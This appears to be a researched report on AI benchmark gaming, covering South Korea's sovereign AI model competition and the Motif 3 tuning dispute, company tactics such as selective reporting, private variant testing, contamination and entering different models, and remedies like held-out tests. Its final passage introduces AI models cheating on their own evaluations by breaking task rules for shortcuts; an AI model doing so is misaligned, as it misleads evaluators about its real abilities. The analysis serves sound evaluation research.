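The chips are probably the main prize. For the second half of 2026, the ministry promised surviving teams about 1,000 advanced Nvidia chips, apparently for each team. An official estimated that renting them for six months would cost around 40 billion won per team (안, 2026, *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억…정부 "모델 고도화 뒷받침"*). An eliminated team therefore loses roughly $30 million worth of computing every half-year.

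### 95% of which model, on which test?

In December 2025, LG presented a model called K-EXAONE with 104% of the benchmark performance of two open-weight rivals, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Alibaba's Qwen3-235B. Anyone can download and run those two models, but OpenAI had more capable models whose weights it had not released, so the result does not show that LG had beaten the target in the first six months.

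LG named its rivals openly, and the comparison makes sense for a customer who wants to run a model on its own machines. K-EXAONE is almost exactly the same size as the Alibaba model. But 104% would be misleading as evidence that LG had met the government's target.

A model that scores 52 on a test is at 104% of a rival that scores 50, but only 65% of a leader that scores 80. Choosing the weaker rival in order to report the higher percentage is gaming the target, even though the numbers are true and the model hasn't changed. Whether LG intended this is unknown.

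The result also depends on the date of the comparison. A team that reaches 95% of the leader's score in January will be at 73% in August if the leader's score rises by 30% and the team's stays the same. A government that wants to declare success can therefore choose the rival, the test and the date after seeing the results.

### Naver Cloud and the "from scratch" rule

The ministry announced the first results in January 2026. LG came first with 90.2 points out of 100, against an average of 79.7, according to The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race*. The ministry had planned to cut one team but cut two. NC AI missed the benchmark threshold. Naver Cloud passed the benchmarks but was cut because the ministry decided that its model wasn't Korean enough.

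Naver's model handled images with a vision encoder, a component that converts pictures into numbers the rest of the model can use. Naver was entitled to use the encoder, which came from Alibaba's open-source Qwen. But the ministry required teams to train the whole model themselves from newly initialised weights, and Naver had used weights that Alibaba had already trained.

Digital Today, a Korean technology news site, reported both sides of the argument that followed. Lee Seong-yeop of Korea University thought the decision was predictable, since the government wanted critical infrastructure to use AI that didn't depend on foreign technology. Lee Kyung-jeon of Kyung Hee University replied that what matters is the right to modify and run the model independently, and that a team with that right doesn't need to build everything from scratch.

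Both sides have a point, because they are talking about different goals. The rule against borrowed parts seems too strict if the goal is security of supply, since Alibaba can't switch off an encoder that Naver runs on its own servers. But if the goal is to find out whether Korean engineers can build such a model, the government learns nothing from a borrowed part. The rule also conflicts with the 95% target, because the quickest way to reach that level of performance is to borrow the best parts available.

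South Korea's check was a good one because the panel of ten outside experts read the teams' technical reports and training logs. This let them judge how each team had made its model, which they could not have learned from any benchmark score. The experts who endorsed China's Hanxin chip only looked at whether it worked. The Korean ministry faulted Naver for missing a requirement, not for deceiving anyone, and Naver accepted the decision.

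With only three teams left, the ministry reopened the competition for a fourth place, and critics complained that it was changing the rules midway. Naver, NC AI and the internet company Kakao all declined to apply. The ministry gave the place to Motif Technologies, a startup it had turned down in the original selection.

### How the top scorer finished last

In August 2026 the ministry judged the four teams again. Benchmarks counted for 40 points, an expert panel for 35 and user ratings for 25. Of the 40 benchmark points, 25 came from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index.

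Artificial Analysis, a private company in San Francisco, runs every test itself instead of relying on developers' own figures. The version of its index that the ministry used combined nine tests, listed in *독파모 글로벌 AI 벤치마크 평가 '이변'* (서, 2026). They include work tasks from real occupations, banking tasks that require the model to use software tools, programming in a command-line terminal, physics problems, very hard exam questions and questions about long documents. Tests of agents (models that carry out tasks in several steps) make up 34% of the index, coding and scientific reasoning 24% each, and general abilities 18%. All the tests are in English.

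Motif's model, Motif 3, scored 47 on the index, ahead of Upstage with 37, SK Telecom with 35 and LG with 31. The ministry said it ranked tenth in the world and was the best model from outside the United States and China (Lee, 2026, *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*). It then finished last in the competition with 65.8 points, behind SK Telecom with 70.6, Upstage with 69.9 and LG with 69.0.

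The ministry published the best score and the average for each part on 20 August, and 서 (2026), in *독파모 2차 세부 평가 공개…SKT·LG 각각 2개 분야 1위*, describes who did the judging. A week later the ministry released the full scores:

| Part | Maximum | Motif | Average of the four teams | Best team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index | 25 | 11.9 | 9.48 | Motif, 11.9 |
| Benchmarks by a Korean government agency, the NIA | 15 | 12.7 | 13.05 | SK Telecom, 13.4 |
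| Panel of ten experts | 35 | 27.1 | 28.75 | LG, 29.5 |
| Ratings by 49 heads of AI startups | 15 | 8.4 | 10.53 | SK Telecom, 11.6 |
| Ratings by 185 members of the public | 10 | 5.7 | 7.03 | LG, 7.6 |
| Total | 100 | 65.8 | 68.8 | SK Telecom, 70.6 |

The ministry seems to have multiplied each index score by 0.25. *모티프, '승복' 9일 만에 '번복'···독파모 이의제기 셈법은* (유, 2026) gives Motif's exact score as 47.4, which converts to 11.9 points. LG's score of 31 converts to about 7.8, so a 16-point lead on the index became a 4-point lead in the competition.

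Motif scored 3.2 points above the average of its three rivals on the index, but 0.5 below it on the Korean benchmarks, 2.2 below with the experts and 4.6 below with the two groups of users combined. Its total was about 4 points below the rivals' average.

Ryu Je-myung, the vice-minister who announced the results, said that the public's ratings hadn't affected which team was eliminated. The scores support this, because without those ratings Motif would still have been last, with 60.1 points to 61.4 for LG, the next lowest. He also said it was hard to call any one part of the evaluation decisive, which is more doubtful. If neither group of users' ratings had counted, LG would have been eliminated instead, with about 50.1 points to Motif's 51.7.

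The conversion formula that Motif complained about mattered. Motif came first among the four teams on the index but got less than half of the available points, while the best team in every other part got at least three-quarters. If the ministry had given the best team on the index all 25 points and the others a proportional share, Motif would have finished with 78.9 and LG with about 77.7, and LG would have been eliminated. This calculation favors Motif because it rescales only the part that Motif won. Rescaling all five parts in the same way puts the two teams within about a point of each other.

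Lee Seung-hyun, who teaches at Gachon University, defended the ministry in a ZDNet Korea column, *모티프의 독파모 평가 이의 제기는 타당한가* (2026). He argued that narrowing the gap was a reasonable correction because nobody knows what a 16-point difference on the index means in practice. That is a good reason to give the index a small weight, but the formula would have narrowed a meaningful gap just as much.

His argument about incentives is better. If the index alone had decided the competition, every team would have trained its models to score well on it in the next round, and the state would have spent a great deal of money to raise the teams' rankings on a San Francisco company's leaderboard.

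It's hard to say why users rated Motif so low. The index doesn't test Korean, and Motif 3 may have been less pleasant to use. Well-known brands could also have had an advantage, and Motif asked the ministry whether the users knew whose model they were rating. Such ratings also depend on the interface and tools around a model, as one software executive pointed out in *독파모 3차 평가 어떻게…전문가들 "벤치마크 다변화·사용성 구체화" 제언* (서, 2026).

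The ministry also praised SK Telecom for its large commercial deployments and Upstage for its work with the web portal Daum. A small research company can't match that reach, however good its model is. But the ministry wanted models that Korean companies would use, and it had agreed on the scoring weights with the teams and published them in advance. Eliminating Motif may therefore have been reasonable even if its model was the most capable.

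### AfterQuery and Motif 3

Motif came first on one index and last on everything else, which invites the suspicion that it trained for the index. People in the industry also had a more specific reason for suspicion. AfterQuery, an American company, uses benchmarks to find a model's weak areas and sells data and training methods to improve them. It approached teams in the competition around the time of a machine-learning conference in South Korea in July and suggested that it could raise their scores on particular benchmarks, according to industry accounts in 서 (2026), *과기정통부, '벤치맥싱' 논란에 독파모 3차 평가 보완 검토…"벤치마크 비중 낮춰야"*.

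AfterQuery later announced on LinkedIn that it had been the "sole data partner" for Motif 3. The post highlighted the model's results on four benchmarks. Two of them, the banking and terminal tests, were in the index the ministry used, and a third had been in an earlier version of the index.

Motif's chief executive, Lim Jung-hwan, replied in an interview for *'독파모 탈락' 모티프 대표 '벤치맥싱 아니다' 항변* (2026) that AfterQuery sells data on many kinds of agent tasks, and that a model needs such data to be generally useful. He argued that if the score then rises by a point or two, it is because the model has become a better agent.

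Rivals weren't satisfied, and one told ZDNet Korea that Motif should publish its scores from before and after it worked with AfterQuery (*이의 제기에 공개된 독파모 점수…참여 업체들 "이젠 모티프가 답할 차례"*, 2026). Another industry source pointed out that SK Telecom had openly included a data company in its own team. The rivals had an interest in discrediting Motif, but their request was fair.

Artificial Analysis had already warned against optimising so heavily for one test that only the score improves, in an email quoted in *독파모 ‘벤치맥싱’ 논란에 AAII 입장…"평가 방법론 지속 업데이트"* (김, 2026). It called using benchmarks to find and fix a model's weaknesses a normal part of development. It looks for signs of over-optimisation in models' answers, reasoning, activity logs and score patterns. It didn't disclose whether it had ever found a case, or what it would do about one.

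The ministry then asked Artificial Analysis to examine the allegations. The company reported finding no evidence of systematic memorisation or of overfitting, which is training so narrow that a model does well on the test but badly on similar tasks. The ministry concluded that the competition had been fair and did not factor the allegations into the scores.

Artificial Analysis's answer offers some reassurance about crude cheating, because a model that had memorised the answers would probably be detectable, for instance if it answered correctly without plausible reasoning. But an industry source objected that the company sees only a model's outputs and can't tell from them what data the developer trained it on. A model trained on thousands of similar banking tasks will reason its way to the right answer like any other good model. The ministry could have asked for more evidence, since its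 own experts had read training logs to decide whether the models were original.

The banking and terminal tests together make up 29% of the index, if the tests in each category count equally and the banking test is one of two agent tests and the terminal test one of two coding tests. Tuning on those two tests alone would have had to raise Motif's scores on them by roughly 35 percentage points each to account for its ten-point lead over Upstage. That would be a very large effect, so at least some of the lead was probably real or came from other tests. AfterQuery may have supplied data that helped with the other tests too.

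A better test would be to compare Motif 3 with a version trained without AfterQuery's data, on both the index's own tests and new tasks that need the same skills. Motif's critics would be right if the data improved scores much more on the index's tests than on the new tasks, and Lim would be right if the improvements were similar.

### How far a data vendor resembles a paper mill

AfterQuery's business looks a bit like a paper mill's. Both sell something that raises a number on which a customer's money or career depends, and both seek customers where the reward is large. A startup that needs $30 million of computing is in a similar position to a hospital doctor who needs a paper. In both cases, the usual check examines the finished product, but the customer makes the purchase earlier and out of sight.

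The comparison fails because training on purchased data may make a company's model better at banking tasks or programming, including tasks that aren't on any test, whereas a doctor who buys a paper learns nothing about cancer. AI companies routinely buy data, and doing so isn't dishonest.

AfterQuery was also more open than a paper mill. It advertised its work with Motif on LinkedIn, whereas a paper mill's customers can lose their grants and titles if anyone finds out. Nobody has produced evidence that AfterQuery sold actual test questions and answers, which would have been much closer to what a paper mill does.

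A better comparison is a private tutor who specialises in one exam. The pupil learns both the subject and how to pass the exam, and nobody can tell from the mark alone how much of each. Motif's critics mostly allege training on questions similar to those in the tests, a practice people disagreed about after the Texarkana schools experiment.

### The objection and the new rules

Motif first accepted its elimination, then filed a formal objection nine days later, on 27 August. It asked for the detailed scores and the reasoning behind them, and said it didn't want to rejoin the competition (Lee, 2026, *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination*). The ministry had held back most of the scores to avoid harming the companies, but published them that evening. Motif then questioned how the ministry had chosen the experts and how the experts had scored, and one of its rivals agreed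 that nobody could tell how either was done.

On 10 September the government agency handling Motif's objection dismissed it. Motif had attached a six-page statement, but the reply gave only the result, according to Edaily's *6장 입장문 냈는데…독파모 이의제기에 돌아온 정부 답변은 ‘기각’ 한줄* (2026). The ministry said it would explain its reasons to Motif separately (ZDNet Korea). An official had said beforehand that the review would mainly check whether the procedure was fair, so the dismissal is little evidence of whether the weights or the formula were sensible. Giving only the result was still a poor way to answer, because ten experts had controlled 35 points and outsiders cannot repeat their judgement.

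On the day Motif objected, the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, publicly questioned whether evaluation methods drawn up a year and a half earlier were still valid when AI changes every three to six months. For the third round, the ministry plans to use a "moving target", adjusting the criteria as the technology changes and discussing them with the remaining teams (서 (2026), in *배경훈 "독파모 평가 방식 재검토"…3차 평가 '무빙 타깃' 적용*).

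A moving target makes tuning harder, since a team can't buy practice data for a test that nobody has chosen yet. But the three remaining teams will help choose the test. All three did worse than Motif on the index and better with experts and users. At least one of them has called for benchmarks to count for less, arguing that even a small model can raise its score by concentrating on one benchmark. That may be true, but the change would also suit that team. Another company in the competition warned that cutting the benchmarks' weight would give more power to the experts, whose marking is even less clear.

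Fixing the skills tested and their weights in the score in advance, while keeping the questions secret, would be safer. Teams would know what to work on but couldn't prepare for specific questions, and the ministry couldn't adjust the criteria after seeing who was ahead.

The 95% target has become less prominent. Motif came tenth on the index, so the leading model must have scored at least 47. Upstage therefore achieved at most about 79% of the leader's score, SK Telecom 74% and LG 66%, and the true figures are probably lower. An easier test might well produce higher percentages. The ministry said in August that the gap between the Korean models and the world's best had narrowed since the first round. That is plausible, but hard to check from the competition's own scores because the two rounds used different tests. LG had the best benchmark results in January but the lowest index score in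 August.

In October, Bae told the National Assembly that the government aimed to bring the models closer to the level of open-weight models used around the world, as Lee (2026) reports in *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*. LG had used the same kind of comparison for its 104%. Bae openly adopted the less ambitious aim because, he said, industry often needs cheap, secure and specialised models more than the most powerful ones. But if the ministry eventually announces that its models have caught up with open-weight rivals, it won't have met the target it set in 2025.

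The ministry expects to choose the two finalists in February 2027. In March it plans to start a separate programme to build a frontier model, one that can compete with the best in the world. The new programme would have 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion), more than 20 times the original project's budget. Choi Kyoung-jin of Gachon University has asked the government to say first what the new programme should achieve, since "today's frontier and next year's frontier are different".

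## How AI companies raise benchmark scores

Nobody established how much of Motif 3's lead in South Korea came from tuning, and similar doubts apply to most published AI scores. A company can use several methods to raise a score by more than its model has improved. The mildest is to leave out bad results, and the most serious is to submit a different model for testing from the one it releases.

### Choosing which results to report

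A company that announces a model chooses the benchmarks, the test conditions and the rivals, as LG did when it reported 104%, and every number it reports can still be true. Reiter (2025) describes a dispute over how OpenAI's o1 model scored on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark. OpenAI reported a much higher score than the researcher Alejandro Cuadron got when he ran the benchmark himself. Reiter thinks the scores differed because OpenAI had adjusted the benchmark in a way that "could perhaps be justified" but that made comparisons with other systems meaningless.

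Companies can also raise a score by spending more on computing power. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* cites an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to do well on the ARC-AGI benchmark. The model did solve the problems, but customers who pay ordinary prices shouldn't expect the same performance.

Benchmarks often rank models differently, which gives companies plenty of room to choose which ones to report. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) ran 61 language models on 24 benchmarks. Their results imply that, ignoring ties, two benchmarks put a pair of models in the same order only about 76% of the time. A company whose model loses to a rival on one benchmark can therefore often find another where its model wins.

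### Testing many versions and publishing the best

Suppose a company has 27 versions of a model, all equally good, with a true score of 1,300 on some leaderboard. Each test result is the true score plus luck, and the luck has a standard deviation of 10 points. If the company tests one version, it gets 1,300 on average. If it tests all 27 and publishes the best result, the chance that none of them beats 1,300 is 1 in 2²⁷, or about 1 in 134 million. When luck follows a bell curve,

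expected best score = true score + (standard deviation of luck × e)

where e depends only on the number of versions:

| Versions tested | e | Average gain when luck has a standard deviation of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 5.6 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 8.5 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 15.4 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 20.0 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 22.5 |

If the versions also differ in quality, with a standard deviation of 10 points, the best of 27 results is on average about 28 points above the mean for all versions. Half of that gap is due to the company finding a better version, and the rest is luck.

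Chatbot Arena was the best-known leaderboard based on votes. Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, wrote that people were judging "billions of dollars of investment" by its scores. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), which examined two million of its votes, reports that Meta tested 27 private versions there over three months before releasing its Llama 4 models in April 2025. Google had 10 private versions in the same period, and academic laboratories had none. Companies didn't have to publish the scores of versions they dropped.

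Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, so they could try the method themselves. They entered two identical copies of one model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, and nine models ranked between them.

LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, pointed out in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the identical models' scores were within each other's margins of error. That is correct, but it doesn't answer the objection, because a company that can choose between two noisy scores can publish the higher one.

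LMArena's argument about the size of the gain is stronger. Singh and colleagues also ran a simulation but reported its result inconsistently, as a gain of about 50 points from testing 20 versions in one place and about 100 points from testing 10 in another. By the formula above, those gains would require standard deviations of roughly 27 and 65 points. LMArena objected that the spread in the simulation was arbitrary and estimated the gain from luck at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes. It added that this gain disappears as people vote on the published model.

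The gain disappears gradually as new votes come in. If the operator pools old and new votes, an 11-point gain from 3,000 votes is still 6.6 points after 2,000 new ones, and by then the company may have already announced its rank. LMArena promised to mark scores as provisional until a model had 2,000 new votes, but only if the company had tested more than ten versions in parallel. Singh and colleagues wanted a ban on withdrawing scores and a limit on private versions, such as three at a time, which would remove most of the advantage.

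The two sides also disagree about which companies could test multiple versions. LMArena says its policy had been public since March 2024 and that any company could test as many versions as LMArena's system could handle. Singh and colleagues say only some companies knew about this. Large companies have more versions to test in either case.

In 2015 the organisers of ImageNet, the image-recognition benchmark, let each team submit results to their test server twice a week. A team from the Chinese company Baidu broke this limit by using at least 30 accounts to submit at least 200 times in under six months, when the rules allowed about 48. The organisers barred Baidu for a year, and Baidu apologised and dismissed the team's leader.

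Baidu had reported an error rate of 4.58%, against Google's 4.82%. With 100,000 test images, an entry's measured error rate varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 0.07 percentage points, so the best of 200 equally good entries would beat their average by about 0.18 points. The real gain from luck was probably smaller, because similar models make mistakes on the same images. Luck alone therefore probably doesn't explain Baidu's 0.24-point lead, although the team could also have used each result to improve its next entry.

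### Training on similar tasks

*Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) studied 56 language models that had not yet been trained to act as chatbots. The models were tested on MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions on many subjects, and GSM8K, which has school mathematics problems. Among models trained with the same amount of computing, those from after November 2023 scored 7 percentage points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K than older ones.

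The researchers then gave every model the same additional training on similar questions, about 100,000 examples for MMLU and 600,000 for GSM8K. The newer models' lead shrank to about half a point on each benchmark, which could easily be chance. In another test, they gave this kind of training only to older models, which then beat copies without the additional training by 9 points on MMLU and 22 on GSM8K.

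The newer models had apparently learned how to handle multiple-choice questions, as well as some of the subject matter. On two other benchmarks, they had a large advantage over older ones when the researchers presented the questions as multiple choice, but none under the usual scoring, which checks the probability a model assigns to each possible answer. If the newer models had only memorised the answers, the change of format shouldn't have mattered so much.

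AI may still have progressed after 2023, because the comparison holds computing power constant and so leaves out whatever companies gained by using more of it. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues consider training on similar tasks acceptable, or at least unavoidable, but they object to comparing models that have had different amounts of it.

Chatbot Arena also gives companies training data. When a visitor's question goes to a model running on its developer's own servers, the developer can keep the question. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI and Google each received about a fifth of all Arena data. To test the effect of this data, the researchers trained a model on different mixtures of Arena and other data. Raising the Arena share from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a related benchmark, from 23.5% to 49.9%, but helped little on other tasks.

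LMArena replied that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions with an AI judge, so the result isn't reliable evidence about the real leaderboard. Singh and colleagues answered that the two rankings have a correlation of 98.6%. But that correlation comes from models that developers hadn't trained for this experiment, and it may not hold for a model trained on Arena data, which is the problem Goodhart described. The experiment shows that training on such data can raise a related score a lot, but not how much it raised any company's position on the Arena.

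### Contamination and the end of SWE-bench Verified

*Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* (2025) describes an extreme case of contamination, in which researchers deliberately trained small, outdated models on public test data. The models got strong leaderboard scores on the material they had seen but didn't do as well on the part of the benchmark kept out of their training.

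Accidental contamination is harder to measure. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 tasks based on real bugs in 12 open-source Python projects. A model gets a description of a bug and the code from before the bug was fixed, and hidden tests check the model's repair. The descriptions, code and correct repairs are all on the public web. OpenAI published the benchmark in 2024 as an improved version of an earlier one, and companies adopted it as a standard measure of programming ability.

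In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons, one of which is that many of the tests were bad. Engineers checked 138 tasks that an earlier OpenAI model had not solved consistently, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In one case, the hidden tests required a function called "get_annotation", a name that appears nowhere in the task description. The tasks they didn't check probably have fewer flaws, because the model solved those more consistently. But the flawed tasks they found make up about 16% of the benchmark, so a model that solved everything else would score about 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%.

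The other reason was contamination. OpenAI had one model question three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about each task for up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce details of some tasks or of the correct repairs. Google's model did so for one task from its identification number alone. The questioning model had the answers, so OpenAI used another model to check that the questions hadn't revealed too much.

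OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. For one of them, the hidden tests required a detail that the task didn't mention. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included that detail, which came from a later version of the software. The 31 tasks are worth 6.2 percentage points, about as much as the best score had risen in the previous six months. This suggests that contamination could be large enough to account for that rise, but it doesn't prove that contamination caused it, since a good programmer might guess some of the missing details.

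OpenAI concluded that further improvements on SWE-bench Verified no longer reflected meaningful improvements in real programming. This seems right for scores near the benchmark's ceiling. Models continued to get better at programming, but the benchmark had become a poor way to measure their progress. Epoch AI, an independent evaluator, now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

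Developers can check their training data for contamination before they train. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes one team's check of 1,535 training tasks against 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks for exact copies, near-copies and tasks with the same meaning. Comparing meaning matters because a search for matching text can miss a paraphrased question, as *BAITBENCH* (2026) notes. Outsiders can't do this check without the training data, and Zhang, Klyman and colleagues found in *Position* (2025) that most models come with no public figures on how far their training and test data overlap.

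### Entering a different model

Meta customised its best-known Chatbot Arena entry, "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", to appeal to human voters. The Maverick model that people could download was a different version. The leaderboard's operator said that Meta "should have made it clearer" that the entry was customised, and promised to tighten the leaderboard's policies (quoted in Willison, 2025). The operator then tested the public version, which ranked below several older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to AINews.

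Meta had some defence. *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, from heise online, points out that the entry's name included the word "experimental" and that the rules didn't specifically forbid customised models. Meta said it experiments with many versions. But readers weren't told that the score came from a different model from the one on offer.

Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit". According to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, he said the team had used different models for different benchmarks. Few people were better placed to know, but LeCun wasn't neutral. He was leaving to start his own company and harshly criticized Meta's management.

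If LeCun's account is right, Llama 4's scores were real but came from a combination of models that nobody could download, so a developer who chose it for those scores could not get what had been tested. Saudi universities' bought affiliations similarly gave them credit for real research done elsewhere. The other ways of raising scores at least measure the model that a customer gets.

### Why rankings can survive when scores don't

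Machine-learning researchers competed on the same ImageNet images for most of a decade, and many suspected that part of the reported progress was illusory. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) rebuilt the benchmark to test this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* They collected new photographs from the same website and period as the originals, had workers label them under the same instructions, and ran old and new models on them.

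| Model | Accuracy on the original test | Accuracy on the new test | Rank, original → new |
|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet (large) | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 → 3 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 → 21 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 43 → 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 → 64 |

"Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?" (2019) tested existing image classifiers on a new test set, built to match the original ImageNet one as closely as possible. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, which for the best model erased about five years of progress, but the ranking of the models hardly changed. On a new test set for CIFAR-10, a benchmark of tiny images, accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points and the ranking again hardly changed.

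Recht and colleagues considered whether scores fell because of bad luck, because researchers had tuned their models to the old images, or because the new images were slightly harder. The last explanation is the likeliest. With 10,000 new images, bad luck could account for only about one point. Tuning should have made the newest models lose the most, because researchers had been reusing the test for longest when they built them, but those models tended to lose less. A model that scored one point higher than another on the old ImageNet test scored about 1.1 points higher on the new one, and for CIFAR-10 the figure was about 1.7. Recht and colleagues could also restore the original scores almost exactly by using only the easiest of their new images.

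Salaudeen and Hardt (2024), in *ImageNot*, built a dataset that matched ImageNet in size but otherwise differed from it as much as possible. They trained the main models of the ImageNet era on it from scratch, and the models ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Hardt concludes that benchmarks reliably produce rankings, but that the scores themselves don't carry over even to similar data.

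A model's result against a percentage target like South Korea's can change with the test, even when the models stay the same. On the original ImageNet test, VGG-19 reached 89.5% of the leading model's accuracy. On the new test, it reached 85.7% of the same model's accuracy. A target defined by rank would have been less affected by the change of test in this case.

### Whether rankings hold for language models

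Hardt doesn't think this stability extends to today's language models. An ImageNet model learned from a known set of images, but companies may have prepared their language models very differently for a particular test.

Leaderboards for language models also tend to combine many tasks, and as in some voting systems, adding weaker competitors can then change which one leads. Suppose a leaderboard orders models by their average rank on three tasks. Model A beats model B on the first two tasks and loses to it on the third, so A leads with an average rank of 1.33 to B's 1.67. Then two weaker models join, finishing behind both A and B on the first two tasks but between B and A on the third, where A drops from second to fourth. A's average rank is now 2 and B's is still 1.67, so B leads even though neither model has changed.

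Zhang and colleagues tested whether equal preparation would make benchmark rankings agree by giving all 61 models the same training for each benchmark before testing them. The share of model pairs that two benchmarks put in the same order rose from about 76% to 88%, and agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) reports a similar effect from a method that needs no separate training data.

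Rankings of language models therefore seem much more consistent once every model has prepared equally. However, Zhang and colleagues tested only open models with at most 14 billion parameters (the numbers set in training), far smaller than the leading models, and used mostly multiple-choice tests. Outsiders usually can't give a leading company's secret model extra training. The adjusted ranking also measures how good a model could become with extra training, whereas most customers use a model as it comes.

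The evidence is mixed when companies haven't prepared their models for a benchmark. Nine language models scored 12 to 15 points lower on the 267 hardest tasks in *L2-Bench* (2026), a language-teaching benchmark, but their order stayed the same. Although that is encouraging, the tasks come from the same benchmark, so a company that had prepared a model for one part had probably prepared it for the other. Among the leading models, a large and consistent lead across unrelated tests is probably real, but a lead of a few points on one leaderboard is weak evidence that a model is better.

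### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematics comes closest to a test that nobody can fake, because a proof checker, a program such as Lean, can verify every step of a proof written in a formal language. If one step doesn't follow, the program rejects the proof, no matter who submitted it. In October 2026 OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how hard certain logic problems are. Many results in computer science had relied on this conjecture. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow writes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the refutation came with a proof checked in Lean, and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days.

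None of the methods above could have produced this result. The model couldn't have memorised the answer, because nobody had it. Trying 200 versions and publishing the best would also have been fine, because a proof found by luck is still valid. In the toy model's terms, k is close to zero. People still have to check that the formal statement matches the company's description of it, but that is far easier than checking the proof. A company can publicise its successes and keep quiet about its failures, so a single proof doesn't show how often a model succeeds.

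In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, objected to AI companies' use of famous problems as a benchmark. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, Terence Tao and the other signatories accept that AI can now solve major problems. They argue that solving problems is only a proxy for the understanding mathematicians want, and that the companies' race is harming the subject.

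Their complaint is similar to Holmstrom and Milgrom's example of teachers paid by test scores, and they aren't accusing anyone of cheating. If anything, a proof checker makes this problem worse, because it measures correctness perfectly but doesn't measure understanding. But the simpler proofs that followed OpenAI's result suggest that a machine's proof can lead people to understand a problem better. How often that happens may depend on whether anyone gets paid or promoted for writing simpler proofs.

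### Secret tests, new questions and outside testers

Most AI abilities have no equivalent of a proof checker, so testers rely on other precautions. Each of them works against some methods and not others:

| Method | Held-out test | New questions each round | Independent evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting only the best results | No help | No help | Helps if the evaluator publishes everything |
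| Testing many versions | Helps if the tester limits entries | Helps, because the winner's luck doesn't carry over | Helps if the evaluator counts every version |
| Training on similar tasks | Little help | Little help, unless the type of task changes too | Little help without access to training data |
| Contamination | Helps until the questions leak | Helps | Little help if the test is public |
| Entering a different model | No help | No help | Helps if the evaluator tests the released model |

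After its experience with SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI recommended tests whose questions have never been public. For GDPval, one of its own tests, specialists write the tasks privately and trained reviewers grade the answers. OpenAI admits that this takes a lot of resources. Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. SWE-bench Verified still had serious flaws after three experts had examined every task. Its tasks were public, so outsiders could inspect them, which they can't do with a secret test.

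A secret test may not stay secret, either. To test a model that runs only on a company's servers, the tester has to send the questions there. The company may promise not to keep them, but outsiders can't easily check. Even a company that never sees the questions can learn from its scores if it enters the same test often enough, which is why ImageNet's organisers limited the number of entries.

New questions solve much of this, but they make scores hard to compare over time. Recht and colleagues followed the original test's procedure as closely as they could, and models still scored at least 11 points lower on the new test. A government that replaced its test every year could easily mistake an easier set of questions for progress. Testers can avoid this by running old and new models on the same new questions, as Recht and colleagues did, but only if the old models are still available. Singh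 and colleagues found that 205 of 243 public models on Chatbot Arena had almost stopped appearing in votes without any announcement.

Chatbot Arena also shows that using new questions doesn't stop companies from tailoring models to a benchmark. Visitors write new questions every day, so a company can't memorise them in advance, but it can learn what kinds of questions visitors ask and what style of answer they prefer, as Meta evidently tried to do.

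Independent evaluators can at least run every model under the same conditions and test the version that customers get. They also have to change their methods as models improve. Epoch AI uses 484 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks. It substantially upgraded the software around its tests in February 2026, so comparing its scores from before and after that date is risky. Lambert (2026), in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma*, argues that companies know how to raise scores, though doing so is expensive, and that creating meaningful tests for the best models is much harder.

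A government with a performance target would probably be safest having an evaluator buy access to the released model like any other customer and test it alongside last year's models on questions written that month. That would deal with most of the methods described here. It would do little about a company that had trained its model on thousands of similar tasks, so the government would have to decide in advance whether that was acceptable.

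## AI models that cheat on their own tests

A company that tests 27 versions of a model and publishes the best result does so deliberately, but a model can also raise its own score in a way that nobody chose or even knew about. The adaptation view therefore treats AI as harder to measure than science. Evaluators usually call this behaviour cheating. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), defines cheating as breaking a task's rules or going outside its scope to reach the goal by a shortcut, without implying that the model means to deceive.

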